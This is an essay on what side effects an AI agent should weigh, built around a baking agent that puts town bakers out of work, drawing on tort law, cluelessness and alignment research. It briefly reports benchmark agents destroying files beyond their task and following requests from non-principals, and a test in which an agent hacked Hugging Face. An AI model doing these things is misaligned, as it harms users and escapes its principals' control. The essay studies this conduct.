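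In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company*, Cardozo (1928) and three of the other six judges decided for the railway. Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". The guards may have been careless with the parcel, but they were not negligent towards a woman standing many feet away, because nobody could have seen that she was in danger.

Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone has a duty to the world at large not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably, and that someone who breaks it must pay for all the "proximate" consequences, even unforeseeable ones. Andrews listed several questions for deciding what is proximate, including whether the connection was direct, whether too many other causes came in between, how remote the result was in time and space, and whether a prudent person could have foreseen it. Andrews didn't claim that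 these questions add up to a principle, and wrote of where the law draws the line, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." For example, if a railway's sparks set fire to a haystack, and the fire spread to the owner's house and a neighbour's, New York's courts let the haystack's owner recover damages but didn't let the neighbour.

Andrews's approach may be fairer to victims, but it can't help an agent choose what to do, because an agent can't plan around consequences that nobody could foresee. Cardozo's rule can help. It requires an injured person to show both that the risk was foreseeable and that the act invaded an interest the law protects. Palsgraf had a right to bodily safety, but nobody could have foreseen the danger to her. The rule covers the smoke, which is foreseeable and wrongs the neighbours. It excludes the closures because the bakers have no right to keep their customers,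 even though anyone could foresee their loss.

The standard needs some adjustment for AI, because Cardozo asked what "ordinary vigilance" would reveal, and an agent may foresee more than any ordinary person. Suppose an agent calculates that the vibration of its ovens will bring down a ceiling two streets away, which no human baker would suspect. It shouldn't be excused for ignoring this just because a human would have missed it. The law gives that excuse little support either, since Cardozo treated wilful harm separately. A better rule would count whatever the agent does predict and, to remove the incentive not to look, whatever a careful agent in its place would have predicted.

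### Effects that nobody can foresee

Under any version of this rule, the agent would ignore butterfly effects, even though they may be far larger than the effects it can predict. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used this problem as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. He argued that an adequate moral theory has to guide us, and that consequentialism can't, because we have no idea what the long-term results of our actions will be.

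Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. An example in the paper shows how far those consequences can reach. Helping an old lady across the road delays both people by a few seconds, which then delays others who cross their paths. If any of them conceives a child that day, it will almost certainly be a different child from the one they would otherwise have had, and that child will do different things for a lifetime.

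Such effects don't fade with time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. They don't cancel out either. Suppose an act has n later effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by the same amount. The typical size of their total is about 0.8 × √n times the size of one effect. With 10,000 effects of 80 coins each, the total is typically about 6,400 coins, good or bad. Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident about which act will actually turn out better.

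But an agent has to choose based on what it expects. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping leads to one. The two stories should therefore get the same probability, so they cancel out when the agent compares the expected value of helping with that of not helping. This gives the agent a good reason to ignore butterfly effects, even though they are large.

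Lenman rejected this kind of reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that we have no evidence to choose between. The principle can contradict itself. If I am about to take a book from my shelf, you might give red a probability of 1/2 because the book is either red or not red, or 1/10 because red is one of ten colours you have listed. Greaves agrees that an unrestricted principle is false, but replies that medical statistics often relies on some version of it. Unlike the two ways of dividing up the colours, the stories about the old lady are exact mirror images.

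Greaves thinks another kind of case is much harder. A charity that gives out bed nets against malaria saves children's lives, but this also affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to give them equal weight. Greaves calls this *complex* cluelessness.

The same thing can happen in the town, where baking brings a net gain of 2,200 coins a day if the bakers find other work. On one reasonable view, closing the bakeries leads young people into better trades, which is worth another 5,000. On another, the townspeople forget how to feed themselves and suffer badly when the agent breaks down, which costs 5,000. The total is 7,200 on the first view and −2,800 on the second. Greaves considers an agent that declines to settle on one view. A liberal rule permits any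 option unless some alternative is better on every reasonable view, and a strict rule forbids an option if an alternative is better on *any* of them. Neither rule would be much use to a designer, because the liberal one permits both baking and not baking and the strict one forbids both.

Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* replies to Lenman with a statistical argument that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if no single result is predictable. For the bakery, that would favour habits such as keeping smoke out of other people's homes. Dorsey's *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world, which few people treat as a reason to stop believing in physical objects. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that Greaves's distinction between simple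 and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

The distinction still seems useful for an agent, even if its boundaries are unclear. The agent can see that nobody is learning to make the rye loaf, so it has evidence about the loss of the craft, but it has none about which children its bread will cause to exist. Uncertainty about how bad the loss would be is not a reason to treat it as unpredictable, like next year's weather.

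### What the word "undesirable" hides

Some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone could write a short rule for which consequences should count. In the instruction "bake bread without undesirable side effects", bread is fairly easy to define, but the meaning of "undesirable" depends on most of human values. To follow the instruction, an agent has to know that smoke in a bedroom is bad, and that the smell of fresh bread there is usually welcome but may not be to someone who is ill. On this view, the instruction may even be harder to define than "work out what people want and do that".

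One response is to limit what an AI takes into account instead of judging its effects. It might, for example, consider only what happens inside one small box. But an AI that ignores everything outside the box could release a huge amount of waste heat into the surrounding room, so this works only if the AI is weak enough or people watch it closely enough. The argument about hidden values seems right about a complete rule. It is less worrying for a single bakery, where an agent that knew about smoke, allergies and fire would already avoid most of the obvious damage. The argument is still a good reason to look for ways to learn what people want kept.

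### Reading preferences from the town

An agent could get some of this information by looking around. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so they have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still standing in a busy room, somebody has probably been avoiding it. In a similar example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot finds a spotless carpet beside a paved path and infers that it should use the path.

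The method works by simulating the past. For each set of preferences that people might have, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have led to the present state:

P(present state | preferences) = Σ P(history | preferences)

It then chooses the preferences that make the present state most likely. Suppose someone has crossed the room ten times. If they didn't care about the vase and had a 50% chance of knocking it over on each trip, the chance of finding it whole would be 1 in 1,024. If they always avoided it, the chance would be 1. Finding the vase whole is therefore strong evidence that they care about it.

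Shah and colleagues tested this in five small worlds and compared it with relative reachability. Both methods protected a vase in the robot's path. In another world, a toy train needed a fresh battery to keep running, and relative reachability discouraged the robot from using one up. The new method inferred from the running train and a missing battery that someone wanted the train to run, so the robot replaced the battery. The method also inferred that people dislike batteries, because the evidence didn't distinguish that from liking trains. In the fifth world, the vase stood where the human had no reason to walk, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence of the human's preferences, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. The robot avoided the vase when it was unsure where the human had started.

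In the town, an agent using this method would probably infer, without any instructions, that people don't want smoke in their homes. If all ten old bakeries have chimneys, somebody must have thought it worth paying to keep the smoke out. The agent would also tend to infer that people want to keep the bakeries, since people have opened them every morning for years and customers have kept them in business. It would add these inferred preferences to the reward for its task. Shah and colleagues warn that the preferences will often conflict with the task reward, because they usually favour the status quo.

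But the bakeries are more like the vase that nobody walked past. Before the agent arrived, no customer could buy a loaf for 2.50 coins, so the customers who kept paying 4 may have wanted only bread, not ten bakeries. The method also assumes that one person's preferences shaped the world, but the town's bakeries resulted from what bakers, customers and landlords each wanted and could afford. And it can miss things that people need but never had to work for, such as the oxygen in the air, an example Shah and colleagues give.

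### Asking before changing things

An agent that can't infer what people want could ask them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it may not, and those it isn't sure about. The agent leaves the uncertain ones alone until someone gives permission. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving boxes, which might contain something fragile, or opening a door. The robot first drops any question that couldn't affect its plans, such as whether it may move a box that isn't on any useful route.

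If an agent can ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a better question. Suppose the baking agent doesn't know whether it may fill the flat with smoke or close the other bakeries, and can ask about only one. A chimney would cost the agent's owner 10 coins a day.

| What the agent has permission for | Owner's profit a day |
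|---|---|
| Neither | 263 |
| Smoke only | 273 |
| Closures only | 1,490 |
| Both | 1,500 |

If the agent asks about the smoke, it might not learn that it is allowed to close the bakeries, and so earn 1,227 coins less than it could have. It asks about the closures instead, because then it can miss out on at most 10 coins. The closures are also what people disagree about most.

This is a sensible way to save people's time, and treating uncertain features as off limits is much safer than assuming the agent may change them. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, covers cases in which the agent knows of no safe plan. The agent asks as few questions as possible until it finds one or proves that none exists. But it can only ask about features that someone has listed, and a lost craft might not be on the list. The answer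 also depends on whom it asks, since the owner would presumably allow the bakeries to close and the bakers would not.

### Relying on a language model's judgement

Language models have learned a great deal about what people care about from what people write, but recent tests suggest that they often fail to work out which side effects an instruction like "without undesirable side effects" covers, even when the damage is much easier to recognize than displacement.

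In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless tasks and checked whether they finished each one and whether they caused a particular kind of damage in doing so. One task was to write a script that added the contents of one file to another and wouldn't add the same text twice if run again. An agent prevented the repetition by emptying the first file, which the user hadn't asked it to change. On average, four leading agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. The share of tasks completed with the damage ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

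These figures show that more capable models cause harm on many of the same tasks as weaker ones, since all four agents were stronger than the models used to find the tasks. The figures don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues reworded each task until some other agent caused harm on it, then kept the 150 best examples out of 1,046.

Models can also be too ready to take other people's wishes into account. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on everyday tasks, such as changing a password, and added complications to the surroundings. One complication gave the agent a reason to change something in an app that the task didn't require. In another, someone who hadn't set the task asked for a different result. With all four complications present, the average success rate fell from 69.5%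 to 31.3%. For the stronger models, the request from another person was the most damaging and made them fail 55% of the tasks they had otherwise passed.

A baking agent with this weakness might raise its prices because a baker wrote to ask it to. That would help the baker, but acting on requests is a poor way to decide which consequences count, because some of the people affected, such as an apprentice the mill never hired, have no reason to write.

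## Should the agent decide, or its principal and the law?

An agent that raised its prices because a baker wrote to it would be overruling its owner. It would also be making economic policy on a small scale, because every customer in town would pay more. So even if the bakers' losses matter, it isn't obvious that the agent should be the one to act on them.

### Aligned with the owner or with the town

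In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two senses of AI alignment. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Social alignment means that its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people using a social network, and it also makes them more politically polarized. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. Similarly, if the ten bakery closures horrify the agent's owner, the agent was badly instructed, but if the owner doesn't care, it is directly aligned.

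Full social alignment would require a complete social ranking of everything the agent might do, and no such ranking exists. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that majority preferences can be circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow later showed that every way of combining individual rankings has problems of this kind unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, which covers only the choices on which people broadly agree. A system is socially aligned if it never contradicts that ranking.

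Nearly everyone in the town would rank baking with a chimney above baking without one, and honest baking above sabotage, but they would disagree about whether the agent should take the whole market or leave some of it to the bakers. Korinek and Balwit think that in some such cases people still agree that the choice should be free. They apply this to two corporations whose AI systems take customers from each other. Each system does the rival great harm, but both are socially aligned, because society accepts competition as long as it benefits consumers and stays within the law. The baking agent passes this test at 2.50 coins a loaf, but would fail if it later charged 6.

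Korinek and Balwit also describe a case that nearly everyone might reject, in which a superhuman AI displaces *all* human labour while people have no other means of living. On their account, displacing ten bakers is acceptable and displacing everybody is not, but they don't specify where between the two the judgement changes.

### The case for leaving it to institutions

Someone who thinks the agent should just bake can argue from four premises:

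1. The task is lawful.
2. Taxes, insurance and competition law exist to deal with the losses.
3. The agent has neither the knowledge nor the mandate to set economic policy.
4. People would not choose an agent that refuses ordinary work.

Lawfulness counts for less when legislators had a different kind of actor in mind. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When following one person took a team of officers, a government could watch only a few suspects, so a law against watching everybody was unnecessary. AI made mass surveillance practical, and the lack of such a law began to matter. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap in employment. A firm that hires people has to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while a firm that uses AI faces few equivalents.

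Some of the agent's advantage could therefore come from the law rather than from its baking. Suppose 0.40 of the 3.20 coins that a baker needs for each loaf goes on charges that apply only to human labour. Without them the baker would need 2.80, which is still more than the agent's 2.50, so the gap in the law doesn't change which of them is cheaper. It easily could if their costs were closer. But an agent can't obey a law that nobody has passed. The council might respond to baking agents with a tax, a notice period or a retraining fund, and an agent that acted on its own guess would be making that choice for the whole town.

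The premise about taxes and insurance is the weakest empirically, since workers can't fully insure their trades and compensation is rare. Its defenders can reply that the agent has no good alternative, because staying out of the market takes far more from everyone else than it saves the bakers. This reply is less convincing if the bakers can't find other work and money matters much more to them than to the people who gain. In that case, the council's failure to act gives someone else a reason to act.

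The agent may well know more than the council does, since it sets the price and can predict roughly when each bakery will close. That is a reason for it to share its forecast, but not to make the decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that its models should not pursue that goal autonomously. Korinek and Balwit give one reason to be wary. A perfect altruist in charge of an AI would achieve social alignment only while the altruist was right about what society wanted, and would become a dictator once the altruist's views differed from society's wishes.

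People often make such choices without a mandate, but they give up their own money. A baker who decides not to open a shop across the street from an old friend loses income, and nobody would call this usurping the council. An agent that holds back gives up its owner's profit and its customers' savings without their agreement, so praising it would be as odd as praising an accountant for donating a client's money to a good cause.

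Users' preferences among agents matter morally because they affect what refusal can achieve. They don't show how an agent should behave, since many users would also choose an agent that lied on their behalf. But if owners drop every agent that hesitates over the bakers, the agents left in use will be those that never hesitate, perhaps not even over smoke. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of its rules for its models, relies on the same pressure. It gives developers who build on its models broad latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market. A rule that binds every agent avoids the problem, because an owner can't escape it by switching agents. Only a government, or all the developers together, can impose such a rule.

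The argument is good for a single bakery in a town with other jobs and a working council, but any of those conditions could fail.

### A million bakeries

One bakery is too small to affect a country's labour market. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to train and can't be copied directly, while copying an AI system takes only computing resources. Suppose a million owners, in baking and other trades, each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy, like the one in the town, brings gains of 3,000 coins a day and displaces ten people. Suppose also that the country has 4 million vacancies at 120 coins a day, and that a coin lost by a displaced worker counts twice as much as a coin gained by someone else.

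| Copies that open | People displaced | Left without work | Gains a day | Losses a day, counted double | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 400,000 | 4 million | 0 | 1,200 million | 640 million | 560 million |
| 1 million | 10 million | 6 million | 3,000 million | 3,040 million | −40 million |

A copy that considers only its own town finds a balance of 1,400 and opens. All the other copies do the same, and together they do slightly more harm than good.

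A cleverer copy might anticipate this. If all the others open, there will be no vacancies left for its ten workers, who will lose 2,000 coins. Counted double, that loss outweighs the gains, so the copy stays shut. But the other copies reason the same way and stay shut too, so the country gets no cheap bread. The best result is for 400,000 to open. Each copy could in theory open with a probability of 40%, if it knew the number of copies and vacancies. A government could reach the same result more easily with licences or a tax.

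So the scale of deployment is a strong objection to letting each agent judge its own effects as though it were the only one. It is less of an objection to leaving the matter to institutions, because somebody has to look at the combined effect of all the copies, and an agent in one shop is badly placed to do that. The agent's developer is better placed, and in a sense has already decided for all million copies by training them to behave in a certain way.

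A developer that trained the agents to hold back would be setting policy as well. If every copy matched the prices of its human rivals, and the other trades resembled baking, customers would miss out on savings of 1,500 million coins a day. A million competing owners whose agents all kept prices up would also closely resemble a cartel, even if the aim was to protect bakers.

### If one agent holds back

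*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that the institutions will keep working. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share that goes to labour has stayed near 60% for more than a century. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting, but also because their work and spending are needed. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the firms that earn those profits can use them to shape its laws.

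This could happen on a small scale in the town. Suppose the council takes a tenth of everyone's income. Before the agent arrives, the ten bakers together pay it 200 coins a day. Afterwards, if they find other work, they pay 120 and the agent's owner pays 150. The council then has more money to compensate the bakers, but more than half of it comes from the owner, who would rather they weren't compensated. If the bakers find no work, all of the council's money comes from the owner.

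Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, told a related story in 2021 about what he called a production web. Companies automate their management a step at a time, and the most automated ones are faster and trade more and more with one another. Each company does what its market rewards, and no single system seizes power, but together they end up using up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air. Critch argued that changing one company wouldn't help much, because another would take its place.

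Kulveit and colleagues similarly conclude that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually give way to those who don't. On this view, if one agent spares the bakers, another will mostly ruin them instead. That is too pessimistic for the case in the table, where restraint by one developer can help as long as it is hard for owners to switch to another. If a developer supplies 600,000 of the million copies and makes all of them hold back, some of their owners will switch. If half do, 700,000 agents still open, but the daily balance is 260 million coins instead of −40 million. If all of them switch, the developer has achieved nothing.

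Both stories are forecasts, and labour's share of income has held up through a century of mechanisation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may replace human thinking in every kind of task. Even in the milder of their two scenarios, people lose their influence over where the economy goes, though they stay rich. If they are right, the premise about taxes and insurance is weaker than the economists' evidence alone suggests. It doesn't follow that a baking agent should refuse to bake. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

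### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The Model Spec now has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

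Two of the other values could cover bystanders. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The ten closures are foreseeable and affect the bakers. But accounting for a consequence might mean avoiding it, mentioning it, or weighing it and carrying on. Care also includes following social and professional norms, which allow a shop to undercut its neighbours.

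The Spec gives each principle a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level principle, but a user can override a user-level one by saying so explicitly. The change most relevant to side effects is that controlling and communicating them is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the principle used to be root-level and regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference because users could already authorize most side effects. For the bakery, the change means an owner can tell the agent to stop bringing up the bakers.

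Some related rules stay at the root level. A model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. The new version also says a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, which would rule out sabotaging a rival's oven through a middleman.

The Spec, in a passage thezvi quotes, warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", because this replaces people's judgement with its own. The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, and then the user decides. The 2025 version said that a model should obey its users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. Its red lines include weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and mass surveillance, and thezvi reports that these haven't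 changed. Baking cheap bread isn't close to any of them, so an agent that followed the Spec would presumably bake, tell its owner if it expected serious side effects, and do what the owner then said.

Anthropic also guides its models with a written document, called a constitution. thezvi's comparison describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue, and says the new Spec has widened this contrast. An agent trained to have a good character probably has more room to care about the bakers, and its owner is less able to predict what it will do about them.

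These documents describe what companies want. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. It also mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, a much clearer violation than anything the baking agent does.

### What developers worry about

A developer usually turns the model from a company like OpenAI into the product that the bakery's owner uses. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 such developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. The developers first chose the three principles that concerned them most for their product, from a list that included human, social and environmental wellbeing. They then ranked five risks they had rated as relevant, and drew a diagram of how their team had tried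 to control one of them.

Developers ranked a risk higher mostly because of its effect on the product. Fourteen considered whether it would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 whether it would cause failures once the product was in use, and 11 whether it would break regulations. They ranked job displacement and users' privacy below these product and business risks. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, whose main worries about AI included privacy and the availability of jobs.

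They attribute this to the firm's procedures for finding risks, not to developers being unaware of displacement. The procedures focused on whether the product works and sells, so they gave developers few chances to raise harms to people outside the firm. Responsibility was also unclear. Fifteen developers described risks that belonged to another team or fell outside their role, and one said "I'm the tech guy" when explaining why regulation was someone else's problem.

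The sample comes from one company, and Lee and colleagues chose people who already had experience dealing with risks, so developers elsewhere may think about displacement even less. The study shows a gap in the institutional argument. The model's maker leaves the decision to developers and users, developers leave societal effects to the organization or the regulator, and the regulator may not yet know about the bakery.

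### Between refusing and obeying

Besides refusing to bake or ignoring the bakers, an agent could refuse to use harm as a means, reduce the harm its task causes as a by-product, or tell its principal about displacement and let the principal choose. It could combine these policies, which do different amounts of good in the town.

Refusing to use harm as a means rules out the sand in the oven and the plan to drive the bakers out with low prices and then charge 6 coins. By competing honestly, the owner gives up about 1,100 coins of long-run value. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar rule in the current Spec. In its example, a user tells the agent to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means necessary, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The agent may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed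 and ask whether the user will pay. Refusing to use harm as a means is the easiest policy to defend, because people who say "by any means" rarely intend it literally, and an owner who did would have no right to ask. The policy protects customers from the 6-coin loaf, but the bakers still lose their 800 coins a day.

The agent can reduce by-product harm by building the chimney and giving the bakers thirty days' notice before the bakery opens. It can usually take such precautions without asking its principal, because they interfere so little with the task. If the chimney cost 300 coins a day instead of 10, the agent should ask first.

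Displacement itself is more expensive to avoid, so here the agent should report what it expects and offer some alternatives. In the town, with other work available at 120 coins, the report might contain these figures:

| Plan | Owner's profit a day | Customers' saving | Bakers' loss | Old bakeries still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 1,000 loaves at 2.50 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 800 | 0 |
| Sell only 500 loaves at 2.50 | 750 | 750 | 760 | 8 |
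| Charge 4 and take an eleventh of the market | 273 | 0 | 182 | 10 |
| Sell 1,000 loaves at 2.50 and pay each baker 80 | 700 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

The second plan is a bad compromise, though it looks fair. Eight bakers stay open by sharing the other 500 loaves, but each earns only 125 coins a day, barely more than the other job pays. As a group, they lose almost as much as if they had all closed. The last plan costs the owner only 50 coins a day more than the second, and nobody in town loses any income. An agent that could respond to the bakers only by baking less would never find this plan, but the owner can choose it because the money is the owner's to give.

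Most owners who stand to make 1,500 coins a day will probably read the report and still pick the first plan. But they can no longer say they didn't know. The report also gives an owner who lives among these people a chance to offer them notice, a job or a few months' pay, which an agent working silently would not. Owners can also set limits in advance. In another example from the Spec, an agent booking a business trip to London first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and then may not exceed them even if doing so would help the user. A bakery's owner could tell the agent to ask before making any price cut it expects to put a shop out of business.

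One of the IBM developers complained that the more they limited an agent's tools, the less valuable it became. Reports and requests for approval also take up the owner's attention. An owner who received a warning about every loaf would soon stop reading the warnings. One report on the whole plan, before the bakery opens, would be enough.

The harder problem is that each principal sees only one town. If a million owners each learn that ten people will lose their work, none of them learns that the total is ten million. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments for AI systems, like the environmental assessments governments require before construction of a highway or oil pipeline. A developer's assessment could include the total. They also think society should impose some norms directly on AI systems as well as on the people who run them, partly because this can make a rule easier to enforce.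 For example, bias is easier to show in a lending algorithm than in a loan officer. A law could make every baking agent report to the council any closures it expects. The agent would then tell outsiders about its owner's plans because the law requires it, and would not have to decide for itself when to override its loyalty to the owner.
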